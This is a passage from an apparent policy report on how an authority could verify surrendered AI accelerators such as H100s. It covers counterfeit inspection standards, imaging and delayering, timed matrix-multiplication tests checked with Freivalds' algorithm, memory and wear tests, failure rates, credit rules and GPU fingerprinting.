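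Baker and colleagues suggest that the designer disclose the relevant parts of the chip's design, and that inspectors take apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, to confirm that the silicon matches. Inspectors would also need to search the design for deliberate weaknesses and supervise how the manufacturer generates keys and signs firmware. Baker and colleagues describe much of this as technically ambitious, and supervision at the factory would come too late for accelerators that already exist.

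Their report also raises a problem particularly relevant to substitution. An inspector has to confirm that the security component is a working part of the chip and not a decoy. Otherwise, a colluding manufacturer could put a small, genuine security processor beside a large area of useless silicon. The processor would sign every report correctly, although the chip could do almost no AI work.

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed defenses against tampering throughout chip design and production. They found that no single technique gives enough protection and recommend several layers of defense. For accelerators from a rival's own chip industry, a receiving authority would therefore have to rely mainly on physical evidence and treat the key as a supplement.

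Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new devices with known ones to check performance claims, and the same comparison could help verify a device's identity. Chinese companies have used Nvidia accelerators for years, including some they bought before any surrender agreement was in prospect. Chinese inspectors could open a few of these and compare them with the ones American data centers surrendered. American inspectors would probably have far fewer Huawei accelerators for comparison.

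## Inspecting the package and the silicon

The receiving authority has to examine the hardware itself when an accelerator is dead and cannot sign a report, when a chip has no usable key, as may be true of an A100, or when the chip maker is under a rival government and can issue false certificates. Commercial laboratories already examine suspect chips for defense suppliers, using tools from magnifying glasses to electron microscopes. Physical tests can establish which chip design is in a package, but they reveal little about whether the chip works.

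### The test standards

The main US standards come from SAE International, an engineering association. AS5553 covers a company's system for avoiding, detecting and disposing of counterfeit parts. It reached its fifth revision in November 2025, according to Leo AI's *AI for Parts & BOM Management*. AS6171 covers the laboratory tests. SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) applies to parts with an unknown chain of custody, which would include surrendered accelerators.

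The AS6171 standard lists 69 defects that can point to a counterfeit, such as damaged terminals, traces of an earlier marking and the wrong materials (*SAE AS6171*, by committee chair Azarian, 2022). A laboratory chooses its tests according to the risk. If the risk is unknown, the default for a complex chip is ten tests. Staff look at every part in the lot, then examine a sample more closely, check it for remarking and resurfacing, and measure it. The other tests cover materials, X-ray images, the inside of the package and basic electrical behavior.

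The target confidence for this set is a 65 percent chance of finding a defect that is present, so the chance of catching a fake depends on how many defects it has. If a fake had three defects, each with an independent 65 percent chance of detection, the laboratory would find at least one with probability 1 − 0.35³, or about 96 percent. But a dead H100 from the holder's own repair bench could pass all nine physical tests, because all its parts are genuine.

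The standards also fit accelerators poorly because an H100 module is an assembly of many parts, and in 2022 the committee was still developing methods for assemblies. The authority would have to write its own procedure, using AS6171 as a guide. The order of tests matters because some destroy evidence needed for others. Hewett's *Methods Used in the Detection of Counterfeit Electronic Components* lists opening the chip before X-ray and acoustic tests, an order that may suit a laboratory with spare chips from the same lot. When accelerators are individually listed, the authority should finish every nondestructive test on a unit before cutting into it.

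### Examining the outside

The cheapest test is to compare the unit with a known genuine one. Staff remove the heat sink, clean off the thermal paste and examine both under magnification. An H100's die is mounted face down with no cover, so the exposed surface is the back of the silicon, which carries the engraved codes. Tiny capacitors, which steady the power supply, sit on the package around the die and the memory stacks.

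The engraving is the easiest of these features to fake. The capacitors are more informative, because their arrangement follows the package's internal wiring and differs between models. A GA102 re-engraved as an AD102, as in the fake RTX 4090s, still has a GA102's capacitors around the die. But a forger could glue capacitors in the right places on a fake that does not have to run, so a mismatch is stronger evidence that a chip is fake than a match is that it is genuine.

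An inspector can tell some models apart by counting memory stacks. A B200 has two large dies and eight stacks, while an H100 has one die and six positions for stacks. The A100 also has six positions and a die of nearly the same size as the H100's, so counting stacks and roughly measuring the die would not expose an A100 marked as an H100.

Laboratories usually test a marking by rubbing it with solvent or scraping the surface around it. These tests suit plastic packages, on which forgers hide sanding marks under a fresh coating. Bare silicon has no coating to dissolve, so a forger would have to grind away the engraving and polish the die, which would leave it slightly thinner than the reference and might change its texture. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017) includes a method for examining surface texture with an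 electron microscope. Even cheap chips sometimes require this level of detail. A Raytheon executive told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his company had to go "down to the microns" to identify some fakes.

X-ray fluorescence identifies materials. The instrument aims X-rays at a spot, and each element there gives off X-rays at characteristic energies. This can reveal the wrong solder or plating. On an accelerator, unfamiliar solder at the edge of the package would suggest that somebody had removed and reattached the package, though an honest repair would leave the same evidence. The method is unlikely to distinguish two Nvidia models made from similar materials. *Degradation Assessment of Microelectronic Devices Using Side-Channel Power Modulation Analysis* (Richman, 2026) lists wrong plating among the mistakes that counterfeiters could learn to avoid.

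### Looking inside an intact package

X-rays show metal clearly but barely show silicon. In many older chips, inspectors look for the fine wires that connect the die to the leads. An accelerator instead has thousands of tiny solder bumps under the die, in a pattern that depends on the design. A plastic die would lack these bumps, and an older model would probably have a different pattern. X-rays should also reveal a blank block substituted for a memory stack, because a real stack contains thousands of vertical copper connections.

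A flat X-ray superimposes the package, the board and the parts on the board's underside. A CT scan combines images from many angles to separate these layers, but takes longer. Neither method shows the transistors well enough to tell a dead die from a working one.

Acoustic microscopes send ultrasound into the part and record the echoes from each internal boundary. The frequencies are typically above 10 megahertz, according to SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Acoustic Microscopy (AM) Test Methods* (2016). The images show cracks, voids and separated layers. These can be signs of earlier use, which proves little about a surrendered accelerator. But air reflects almost all ultrasound, so the test could reveal a false die glued on with gaps beneath it.

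Infrared imaging is probably the most useful of the harmless tests because it shows the circuit itself. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) shone this light through the backs of chips and used a lightly modified digital camera to record the reflections from the lowest metal layers. The chips were in small packages that leave the back of the silicon accessible, as an H100's package does once the heat sink is off. A large accelerator die may be thicker or absorb more of the light, so the authority would have to try the method on genuine units first.

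The images show features about a micrometer across, which is far too coarse to show individual transistors. A lens using light of wavelength λ can separate details about λ/(2NA) apart, where the numerical aperture NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In air, NA cannot exceed 1, so light of 1.1 micrometers resolves about 0.55 micrometers at best. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) describes placing a silicon hemisphere against the chip to improve the resolution. Silicon's refractive index of about 3.5 could lower the limit to about 0.16 micrometers, but neighboring transistors in an H100 are only about 0.05 micrometers apart.

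The authority can identify most models by the arrangement of their large blocks of computing circuits and on-chip memory, which are millimeters across, so it doesn't need to see transistors. This arrangement differs between an A100 and an H100, but not between an H100 and the slower H20, which uses a version of the same die. To catch an H20 with H100 markings, the authority would have to rely on the production record or a timed calculation.

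### Opening the chip

Laboratories usually open a plastic-packaged chip by dissolving or cutting away the material over the die. They can then read the copyright dates and part codes that designers often put in the top metal layer. An accelerator's die is already exposed, but its top metal layer faces down, so the authority would have to separate the die from the package or grind through from one side. It would have to examine the memory stacks separately, for example by cutting through the side to count their layers.

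Opening a chip gives strong evidence of who designed the die, but it won't expose a die the factory rejected, because a reject has the same layout and codes as a good one. It may also miss a deliberate alteration. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes the thorough approach, in which a laboratory strips the layers one by one, photographs each with an electron microscope and compares the images with those of a trusted chip. According to the paper, this is practical only for a small number of chips.

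The best public test of this kind of imaging is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues looked for tiny changes to a circuit. For each of four chips, one group created ten mismatches between the silicon and its design file, and the other group had to find them. The mismatches involved logic cells, the small groups of transistors from which designers build a chip. In some places the chip had an extra cell, and in others one cell had replaced another.

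The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip down to the lowest layer, then photographed that layer with an electron microscope. Software compared each cell in the images with the design file. The four chips came from successively finer manufacturing generations, which the industry names in nanometers.

| Chip generation | Cells | Extra cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging and analysis |
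|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | About 36 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | About 26 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | About 58 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | About 40 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms. The three changes they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features. The team thinks better images and software would help, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* suggests that machine learning could probably find the missed changes.

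Scaling this up to an accelerator would be very hard. Photographing less than one square millimeter of the 28-nanometer chip took about 36 hours. An H100 die is about 850 times that area, so the same microscope would need roughly three and a half years, before allowing for the H100's much finer circuits. At the 28-nanometer chip's false alarm rate, a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms to check.

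Few surrendered accelerators would justify this effort, because a holder without a chip factory cannot alter individual cells. The exception is a chip whose manufacturer might be helping the holder cheat, for example by surrounding a genuine security processor with useless silicon. Inspectors could photograph small patches of the die at random. If half the die were useless and a patch could reveal it, five patches would have a 97 percent chance of including a useless area. Inspectors would have to examine the metal layers as well as the transistors, because a factory could print normal-looking transistors and leave out some of the wiring above them.

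### How often laboratories are right

Test laboratories often misjudge parts. Stephen Foster (2022), of the Defense Logistics Agency, describes exercises in which several laboratories examined the same parts. The rate of false positives or false negatives was typically above 10 percent and reached 64 percent in the worst cases. Laboratories with high staff turnover were less accurate. Results improved from year to year after the organizers gave each laboratory detailed feedback.

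A blind study at the University of Maryland, which ended in December 2020, was more encouraging. Richman (2022) reports that laboratories using AS6171 examined five part numbers that included remarked, recycled and cloned chips. They could identify the counterfeits if they followed the standard, but they differed substantially in which defects they reported. External visual inspection did particularly well on all five, which is useful to a receiving authority because it is also one of the cheapest tests.

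The clones were harder to detect. *Analysis of Standards-Based Counterfeit Microelectronics Detection Methods* (Richman, Azarian and colleagues, 2025) found that two of the cloned part numbers had few defects, all of which a counterfeiter could correct. A working clone of an H100 is unlikely, for the reasons given earlier, but the finding also applies to lookalikes. The tests rely partly on forgers making careless mistakes, and a holder trying to keep a $31,000 accelerator has reason to avoid them.

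Software could reduce the differences between inspectors. *FedEDAuth* (Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier that labeled chips as authentic or counterfeit with 94.17 percent accuracy, and cites an earlier system that reached 83 percent. Accuracy combines missed fakes with false alarms, so these figures do not show which mistake was more common. A classifier for accelerators would also need training pictures of convincing fakes, and few exist.

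When most surrendered chips are genuine, even a modest error rate can make most rejections wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 surrendered accelerators are fake, and a laboratory misses 10 percent of fakes and wrongly rejects 10 percent of genuine units. It would catch 90 fakes and reject 990 genuine accelerators, so about 92 percent of its rejections would be wrong. A second laboratory would help, but less than multiplying the two error rates suggests, because both laboratories might misread the same repair marks.

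Better inspection cannot always settle whether a part is authentic. I-Connect007 describes a comparison of fifteen suspect parts with one authentic part from an approved supplier. The examiners found defects in the suspect parts, but an approved treatment for parts stored more than three years could have caused them. Only further analysis showed subtle differences from the authentic part. Surrendered accelerators would raise the same problem, because years of heat, cleaning and repair leave marks that resemble tampering.

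Published prices give only a rough idea of the cost. NTS's *Counterfeit Component Testing, Inspection & Certification Programs* quotes $800 to $2,000 to screen a lot of fewer than 200 parts, depending on whether a visual check finds the problem or the laboratory has to destroy parts. Spending $2,000 on a single H100 would add about 6 percent to its price. Time may limit testing more than cost does. University of Florida's *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2018) reports that the tests in existing standards take several hours per part. At four hours each, testing 10,000 accelerators would take about 20 full-time technicians a year.

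### Destructive tests and disputes

A commercial buyer opens only a few chips from each lot, because opening a chip ruins it. A surrender program will shred the accelerators anyway, so it loses no usable hardware by testing them destructively. The authority could grind into every suspicious unit, and a holder who expected this would have to make the inside of a fake convincing too.

Destructive testing makes a laboratory's mistakes hard to correct. A buyer who rejects a good chip can usually return it or send it to another laboratory. If the authority destroys a genuine H100 during testing and calls it a fake, it cannot give the chip back, and the remains may not be good enough for a second opinion. The holder then loses the credit, possibly pays a fine, and may be unable to prove that the chip was real.

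The authority should therefore treat a failed inspection as a reason to investigate further. IDA, a nonprofit that advises the US government on defense, uses "suspect counterfeit" for a screening result, to distinguish it from whether the part is actually counterfeit and from any legal finding. A suspect accelerator could go into storage with its images, measurements and test records until the holder accepts the result or appeals. The holder's own experts could attend the tests that don't damage the chip and take their own pictures, which would make it harder for either side to invent evidence later.

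The authority could saw the die in half after completing all tests that require running the chip, which would make the stored unit worthless to a thief. Most of the layout would remain for another laboratory to examine, and the two sides could each keep half. No one could use the halves to determine whether the chip had worked, so the authority would have to resolve that question before cutting.

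A holder needs to see the evidence to answer an accusation, but the details could help a forger make better fakes. As a compromise, the authority could show the images to a neutral panel and give the holder only the general reason for the rejection. A state might refuse this arrangement if large penalties depended on it.

### Reference units and trade secrets

Almost every test in this section compares the suspect unit with a genuine one, so the authority needs reference units. One of each model would not be enough, because Nvidia buys memory stacks from several companies and may change capacitors, board parts or engraving during a model's production. An inspector who had seen only an early H100 might reject a genuine later one for having different parts. The manufacturer should supply examples of every version and a dated list of the changes.

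A false reference chip would cause worse errors than a missing one. If a Chinese manufacturer gave American inspectors specially made accelerators as references, matching fakes would pass and older genuine units would fail. Units bought before anyone proposed the agreement would be safer references. The inspectors could also compare surrendered units with each other, but this would not help if one factory had made all the fakes.

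Manufacturers may object that inspection would expose their secrets, since detailed pictures of an H100 could help a rival learn how Nvidia arranges its circuits and how TSMC makes them. The objection is strongest when inspectors compare the chip with its design files, as in Puschner and colleagues' experiment. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) describes a similar method that needs detailed layouts of the standard cells, which come from the chip factory's confidential design kit. It also reports that many cells look alike in microscope images, so sharing the files would not guarantee a clear answer.

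Photographs alone from a surrender program would reveal little new to China about Nvidia's accelerators, which weakens the objection. China already has large numbers of these chips, and a state laboratory can cut them open at any time. The objection is stronger for chips that a company has never sold, such as those Google keeps in its own data centers, because surrender might give a rival its first close look at them.

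The authority could limit what it learns by using the coarsest test that answers its question. An infrared image with micrometer detail can show which die is in the package without revealing the transistor layout. When the authority needs more detail, inspectors could work in a guarded room on equipment with no outside connection and take away only the result. Any disputed images would have to stay in the room under the control of both sides, since either side could otherwise delete or alter them.

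Lodge and colleagues propose a system that lets companies pool evidence without sharing images. Each company trains a shared classifier on its own images and sends only the changes to the model. An earlier study by the group found that an attacker with as little as 4.46 percent of the training data could corrupt the classifier without detection. In tests with 50 participants, their new method caught every malicious one by comparing numerical summaries of each participant's images with those of a trusted reference set. Rival states would still need to agree on who keeps the reference set and whose accelerators it includes.

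## Running the chip: speed, memory, wear and individual variation

A dead H100 can pass every inspection of its package and die, and the much slower H20 uses a version of the H100's die. Neither can complete a demanding task as fast as a working H100, so the receiving authority can give each accelerator such a task, time it and check the answer. It can also test the memory, look for wear and, in some cases, identify an individual chip by tiny manufacturing differences.

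### A multiplication with a time limit

The natural speed test is to multiply two large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Most of the arithmetic in AI models consists of such multiplications, and accelerators have special circuits for them called tensor cores. A chip that multiplies matrices slowly is not much use for AI, regardless of how it is labeled.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested an H100 by multiplying matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. Each entry in the product of two n × n matrices is a sum of n smaller products, so it takes n multiplications and about n additions. There are n² entries, so the total is about 2n³ operations, or 7.0 × 10¹³ for matrices of this size.

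Nvidia lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. According to a footnote in an early Nvidia data sheet (2024), such figures assume sparsity, and speeds are half as high without it. Sparsity means that two of every four values are zero, so the chip can skip them. Matrices of random numbers lack these zeros, so the usable peak is about 989 trillion and the multiplication takes at least 71 milliseconds. Nvidia's A100 data sheet gives 312 trillion without sparsity, so an A100 needs at least 226 milliseconds.

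The table does the same calculation for other models. The H20's speed follows from the 15 percent ratio given earlier.

| Accelerator | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Shortest possible time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | About 148 | 475 ms | 96 GB |
| A100 | 312 | 226 ms | 40 or 80 GB |
| H100, PCIe card | 756 | 93 ms | 80 GB |
| H100, SXM module | 989 | 71 ms | 80 GB |
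| H200, SXM module | 989 | 71 ms | 141 GB |

Real chips fall short of these speeds. *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (He, 2024) reports 258 trillion operations per second on a large multiplication, or 83 percent of the peak, which implies a peak close to the A100's. At that efficiency, an A100 would take about 270 milliseconds and an H100 module about 86. The H100 may do worse, because it can draw up to 700 watts and slows down when it reaches its power limit.

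A limit of 150 milliseconds would allow for this. An H100 module would pass if it reached 47 percent of its peak, while an A100 would need about 150 percent of its own. *peak FLOPS*, a page of notes on measuring processor speed, gives the A100's top clock speed as 1,410 megahertz, and to pass it would have to run at about 2,100 megahertz without wasting a cycle. The H100 PCIe card would need 62 percent of its peak, which may be too strict for a card with half the module's power. A limit of 200 milliseconds would suit it better and still exclude the A100. The authority has to know which version it is testing, which the production record should show.

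The authority should set the final limits by running its own program on many known genuine units. Aditya Ujeniya found that a GPU lowered its clock speed and worked more slowly when the matrices contained random data than when they contained constant data. According to *The Million Dollar Matrix Multiply*, matrix size, software versions and manufacturing differences between chips also affect speed. AMD distinguishes its accelerators' peak speed from the highest speed they can sustain across a range of matrix sizes, as Masters (2026) explains in *Completing the GPU Performance Picture*. The sustained figure would be the better starting point for a limit.

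A well-designed task can take nearly the same time on every run on a single chip. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for the A100 that kept the whole chip busy for an average of 0.4941 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Adding a single instruction to the repeated part of the program raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, a detectable increase. A receiving authority doesn't need this precision to tell an A100 from an H100, but such precision could help reveal a unit that has lost part of its speed.

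Timing is probably most useful against the H20. Altered firmware might make an A100 identify itself as an H100, but the two generations use different machine instructions, so the A100 could not run a program compiled only for the H100. An H20 can run the same program, but would take more than three times the 150-millisecond limit. The H800, another version for China, would pass, because Nvidia mainly slowed its connections to other accelerators. To catch an H800, the authority would have to time those connections.

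### Checking the product

The authority also has to verify the product, since a chip could return a wrong answer quickly. An ordinary server processor could repeat the multiplication in perhaps a minute, which is fast enough for one multiplication but too slow for the thousands in a longer test. Freivalds' algorithm, published in 1977, can check each product with much less computation.

Suppose the accelerator receives matrices A and B and returns C, which should equal A × B. The authority picks a random list of zeros and ones, ω, with one entry for each column of B. It multiplies B by ω, then multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by ω. The two answers agree if C is correct, but they agree with a probability of at most one half if C is wrong (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017, *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*).

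Their paper gives a small example. A has rows (2, 3) and (3, 4), and B has rows (1, −6) and (1, 6). The correct product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). If the chip swaps the columns and returns (6, 5) and (6, 7), every row and column still adds up to the right total, so comparing totals would miss the error. With ω = (1, 0), the authority gets (5, 7) from A and B but (6, 6) from C, so it rejects the answer. With ω = (1, 1), it gets (11, 13) both ways, so it accepts the answer. Two of the four possible lists expose the error.

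In general, if C is wrong, the difference between A × B and C has at least one nonzero entry. With all other values in ω fixed, changing the value that multiplies this entry from zero to one changes the result for the entry's row, so at most one of the two choices can make the error disappear.

Repeating the check with new random lists quickly reduces the risk of accepting a wrong product. Monfared and colleagues used five rounds, which leaves a risk of at most 1 in 32. Twenty rounds reduce it to less than one in a million. Each round takes about 6n² operations, so twenty rounds require about 550 times less work than the original multiplication. By comparison, the system of Ivanov and colleagues recalculated the whole answer on an ordinary processor, which took at least 21.6 seconds for a half-second test.

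The authority must choose the list ω after the accelerator has committed to its answer. Otherwise a fake could produce a matrix that gives the right result for that one list, which takes far less work than a real multiplication. Sending the whole product C before the clock stops would also add the transfer time to the measurement. In practice, the authority can send a short random seed, and the accelerator generates A and B from it. The accelerator returns a digest of C, a short code that would change if C changed, and the clock stops. It then sends C, and the authority checks C against the digest and with Freivalds' test.

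Because of rounding, a GPU can get a slightly different total when it adds the same numbers in a different order. Monfared and colleagues suggest accepting differences below a small tolerance, or using whole-number arithmetic in which the results must match exactly. But if the whole numbers are small, an A100 could use 8-bit integer arithmetic, which it can do at 624 trillion operations per second, and beat the limit by finishing in as little as 113 milliseconds. The authority should use numbers that need all 16 bits, and a tolerance tight enough to reject an 8-bit approximation.

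Ji and colleagues replace the zeros and ones with random numbers from a bell curve, which works better with rounding. If the errors in a product were typically a thousand times the tolerance, one round of the check would accept it less than 0.1 percent of the time.

### Several chips working as one

Matrix multiplication is easy to divide, so two A100s could each calculate half the product and, at 83 percent efficiency, finish in about 136 milliseconds. At the price quoted earlier, the pair would cost about $15,600, half as much as the H100 that the holder kept. They would not fit unnoticed on an H100 module, but they could sit elsewhere in a server that the holder supplied, or in the next room.

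The time limit therefore shows how much computing power is working on the task, but not where those chips are. The authority has to test one module at a time in its own isolated server, as it would to stop a fake from relaying questions to a genuine chip. It could also measure the module's electricity use. A fake that leaves the work to other chips would draw much less than the hundreds of watts an H100 uses at full load, unless the forger added a heater.

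A task in which each step needs the previous result would prevent sharing, because extra chips cannot speed it up. Monfared and colleagues tested one in which the chip repeatedly squares a large number. But speed on such a task depends mainly on how quickly a chip can do one step after another, which differs much less between models than the number of steps they can do at once. The task would therefore be a poor way to distinguish an A100 from an H100.

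Monfared and colleagues designed their four tests to detect secret use of a GPU. Two of them, including the one based on matrix multiplication, are puzzles that take a random number of attempts to solve, so about 5 percent of honest solutions would take more than three times the average. A receiving authority would do better with a fixed multiplication, which requires the same amount of work every time. The researchers did not calculate how often their tests would pass a GPU that should fail or fail one that should pass, so the authority would need to run its own trials.

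### Testing the memory

Computing speed alone cannot distinguish an H100 from an H200, because the two modules have the same peak and differ only in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and can move 3.35 terabytes per second, while Nvidia lists 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200. The 40- and 80-gigabyte versions of the A100 also compute equally fast, so a holder who owes the larger version could hand in the smaller one and pass every test of multiplication speed.

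To test capacity, the authority fills almost all the claimed memory with random data and reads it back. The data should be random because a forger could store a repeating pattern once and reproduce it on demand. It should come from the authority's server because the module could keep a seed and regenerate the data from it. Sending 135 gigabytes would take a few seconds. An H100 relabeled as an H200 could hold at most 80 gigabytes, so about 41 percent of the data would be missing. If the authority checked 20 random blocks, the fake would have all of them only about once in 35,000 attempts. Reading everything back is only slightly slower and would also find faulty memory.

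A forger might hide cheaper memory on the board to hold data that doesn't fit in the chip's own memory. Timing exposes this because ordinary memory is much slower. Monfared and colleagues placed 60 gigabytes of random data either in an H100's own memory or in the server's main memory, then had the GPU compute a result from it. Over 550 measurements, the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds, which made them easy to tell apart. Hidden memory on the module might be faster than the server's, but matching an H200's speed would require the same expensive memory stacks that Nvidia uses.

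Measuring the layout of the memory can also identify a chip's generation without relying on its firmware. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* measured how long each computing block took to reach different parts of the memory. A V100 behaved as a single unit. An H200's blocks split into two groups of 66, and access across the split took 31 extra clock cycles. A B200's blocks split into two groups of 74, one on each of its two dies. This method probably cannot distinguish an H100 from an H200, since they use versions of the same die.

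### How many units should be dead

An authority needs to know how often accelerators fail, because rejecting every failed unit as fraudulent would punish honest holders. Published rates differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because they cover different events. The table converts the rates to a common scale, assuming each applies to individual accelerators.

| System | What the rate counts | Per 100 units a year |
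|---|---|---|
| Delta, a US supercomputer with A100s and H100s | GPUs that staff physically replaced | 0.45 |
| Estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs | One failure every 30 minutes | About 18 |
| Titan, a US supercomputer, 2012–2019 | GPUs that failed, after 2.8 years on average | About 30 |
| Cluster that trained the language model BlueLM | Hardware failures, 0.1 percent a day | About 37 |
| IBM's AI clusters | Hardware failures, 2–5 percent a month | 24–60 |

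The estimate for 100,000 GPUs appears in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a smaller cluster, and IBM's figures appear in *ReviveMoE* (2026). The Titan rate comes from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), that cluster began with a failure rate of 2 percent a day, and engineers reduced it by fixing recurring faults. Rates also change over time within one system. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a sevenfold variation in a cluster of 16,000 A100s.

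Most failures are not permanent. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of error records from Delta. They counted 2,136 errors in a small control processor on the A100 and A40 (a related Nvidia model), and more than 99 percent of them made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. In another 31 cases the server could no longer find the GPU, often a sign of a loose connection. The authority should therefore reseat the module, restart the server and try again before recording a failure.

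How many dead units should raise suspicion depends on the failure rate used for comparison. In a delivery of 500 accelerators that have run for three years, Delta's replacement rate predicts about 7 dead units. At Titan's rate, more than half would have failed. Fifty dead units would therefore be alarming for a model as reliable as Delta's GPUs, but not for one as bad as Titan's. Titan seems to have had an unusually poor batch, since replacement GPUs installed in 2017 lasted longer. The best comparison would be the holder's own maintenance records from before the program gave anyone a reason to falsify them.

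### Signs of wear

The memory in Nvidia's recent accelerators is divided into rows, some of which are spares. When a row develops a serious fault, the chip replaces it with a spare and records the change. An A100 can make up to 512 such replacements, and the authority can read the count from a working chip. A high count suggests a worn or defective unit, and a failed replacement means the affected part of the memory has run out of spares.

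Serious memory faults are rare. Cui and colleagues found errors too large for automatic correction on only six of Delta's 848 A100 and A40 GPUs. Most occurred while Delta was still being tested, which suggests early defects rather than wear. An operator that kept the units it rejected during installation would already have a supply of faulty accelerators to hand in.

Transistors also switch more slowly as they age, so an old chip may need a slightly higher voltage to run at a given clock speed without errors. The authority could raise the clock speed in steps until errors appear and compare the result with other units. But new chips also differ in how fast they can run, so without a measurement from early in the chip's life, the authority could not tell whether it had slowed with age or had been slow when new.

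Holders should not be penalized for ordinary wear, but the authority does need to find units that start normally and then give wrong answers once they get hot. It could fill each unit's memory and run multiplications for half an hour, checking each result with Freivalds' algorithm. At 120 milliseconds each, that would be about 15,000 multiplications. Ten test servers, each testing one accelerator at a time, would need about three weeks of running time for 10,000 units.

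### Credit for broken accelerators

Full credit for broken units suits a program that lists specific accelerators better than one that sets a quota, because refusing credit for a broken unit on the list would leave an entry that nobody could close. Collecting dead units also has a security benefit, since the fault may be on the board and someone could move the die to another board and use it again. The authority would still have to confirm that the unit was the listed one, which for a dead chip might mean opening the package.

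Suppose an operator has 10,000 working H100s and 135 dead ones, the number that Delta's rate would produce in three years, and must surrender 5,000. If dead units get full credit toward the quota, it can hand in all 135 with 4,865 working ones and keep 5,135 working H100s instead of 5,000.

Giving no credit for dead units removes this advantage. But broken accelerators would then stay in storerooms and repair shops, where they could supply parts. Holders would also bear the risk of damage on the way to the authority, and might claim that its staff broke a working unit by handling it roughly.

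The fairest rule for a quota of computing capacity is to credit each chip in proportion to its measured speed. An H100 running at 60 percent of normal speed would count as 0.6 of an H100, so a holder would gain nothing by surrendering its slowest chips. However, this rule ignores reliability. A chip that makes one mistake an hour may run at full speed and still be nearly useless for training a large model. Holders would also dispute small differences in the measurements, especially if a warm test room slowed their chips.

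The authority could reasonably compromise by giving full credit for listed units once it has identified them, and counting only working units toward a quota. It could still collect other dead accelerators for a small payment, as in the buyback of broken chips described earlier, but the payment should stay below the cost of making a convincing fake.

### Recognizing an individual chip

Speed and memory tests can show that a unit performs like an H100, but they can't identify the individual chip. A certified key normally does that. If the chip has no key, or the authority fears that someone has copied the key, manufacturing variation may offer another way to identify the chip.

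Transistors and wires differ slightly in size from chip to chip. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit or measurement that turns these differences into an identifier. *Towards Implementation of Robust and Low-Cost Security Primitives for Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2018) traces the idea to research in the early 2000s. A PUF does not need a stored secret, so a thief has no key to read out.

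A common version uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Small differences inside each cell make it tend toward one value, so the same chip produces nearly the same pattern each time. *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (2015) looked for these patterns in ordinary computer hardware. The paper describes a laptop that briefly filled part of its screen with randomly colored pixels at startup, which suggested that the pixels might reflect a usable pattern.

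Identification begins with enrollment, in which someone measures a chip known to be genuine and stores the result. Suppose the authority enrolls 128 memory cells. A later reading of the same chip might differ in 10 of the 128 bits, or 8 percent, because of electrical noise. A different chip should differ in about 64, or half, because each bit has an even chance of matching. The authority could accept a reading if no more than 32 bits, or 25 percent, differ. If the bits are independent, a different chip would pass less than once in 100 million attempts, and the enrolled chip would fail even less often.

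Changes in the chip can worsen these odds. If heat and age raised the average difference between readings from 8 to 20 percent, the authority would wrongly reject the enrolled chip about 7 percent of the time. It could raise the threshold, but that would make it easier for another chip to pass.

### Experiments on GPUs

Existing accelerators do not give customers a purpose-built physical unclonable function (PUF), so researchers use software to measure differences in speed, a method called GPU fingerprinting. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed how a website could try to distinguish graphics processors of the same model. The website has the processor draw points and gives selected computing units a slow task. The drawing finishes only when the slowest unit does, so the timing reveals how the units differ.

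Tee and Happel tested a fingerprinting method for AI accelerators on 24 rented H200s. All the computing blocks on a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it becomes the fingerprint. A random seed changes the delays and the participating threads, so each seed should produce a different fingerprint. Tee and Happel ran each of two seeds ten times on every GPU, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each.

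Eight runs per seed served for enrollment and the other two for identification. The nearest enrolled fingerprint belonged to the correct GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Running the test twice and using the better match identified every GPU correctly. Because the sample was small, the true accuracy of the double test could still be as low as 98.5 percent.

These results are encouraging for identical products, but a receiving authority has a harder problem. Even at 98.8 percent accuracy, it would misidentify about 120 of 10,000 accelerators, and accuracy would probably fall with more candidates to confuse. The test also looked for the nearest match among enrolled GPUs, so a 25th H200 that nobody had enrolled would still be matched to one of them. The authority would need a threshold for rejecting unenrolled GPUs, and the 98.8 percent figure does not measure how well one would work. Fingerprints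 from the same GPU occasionally differed a lot, so a strict threshold would sometimes reject enrolled GPUs too.

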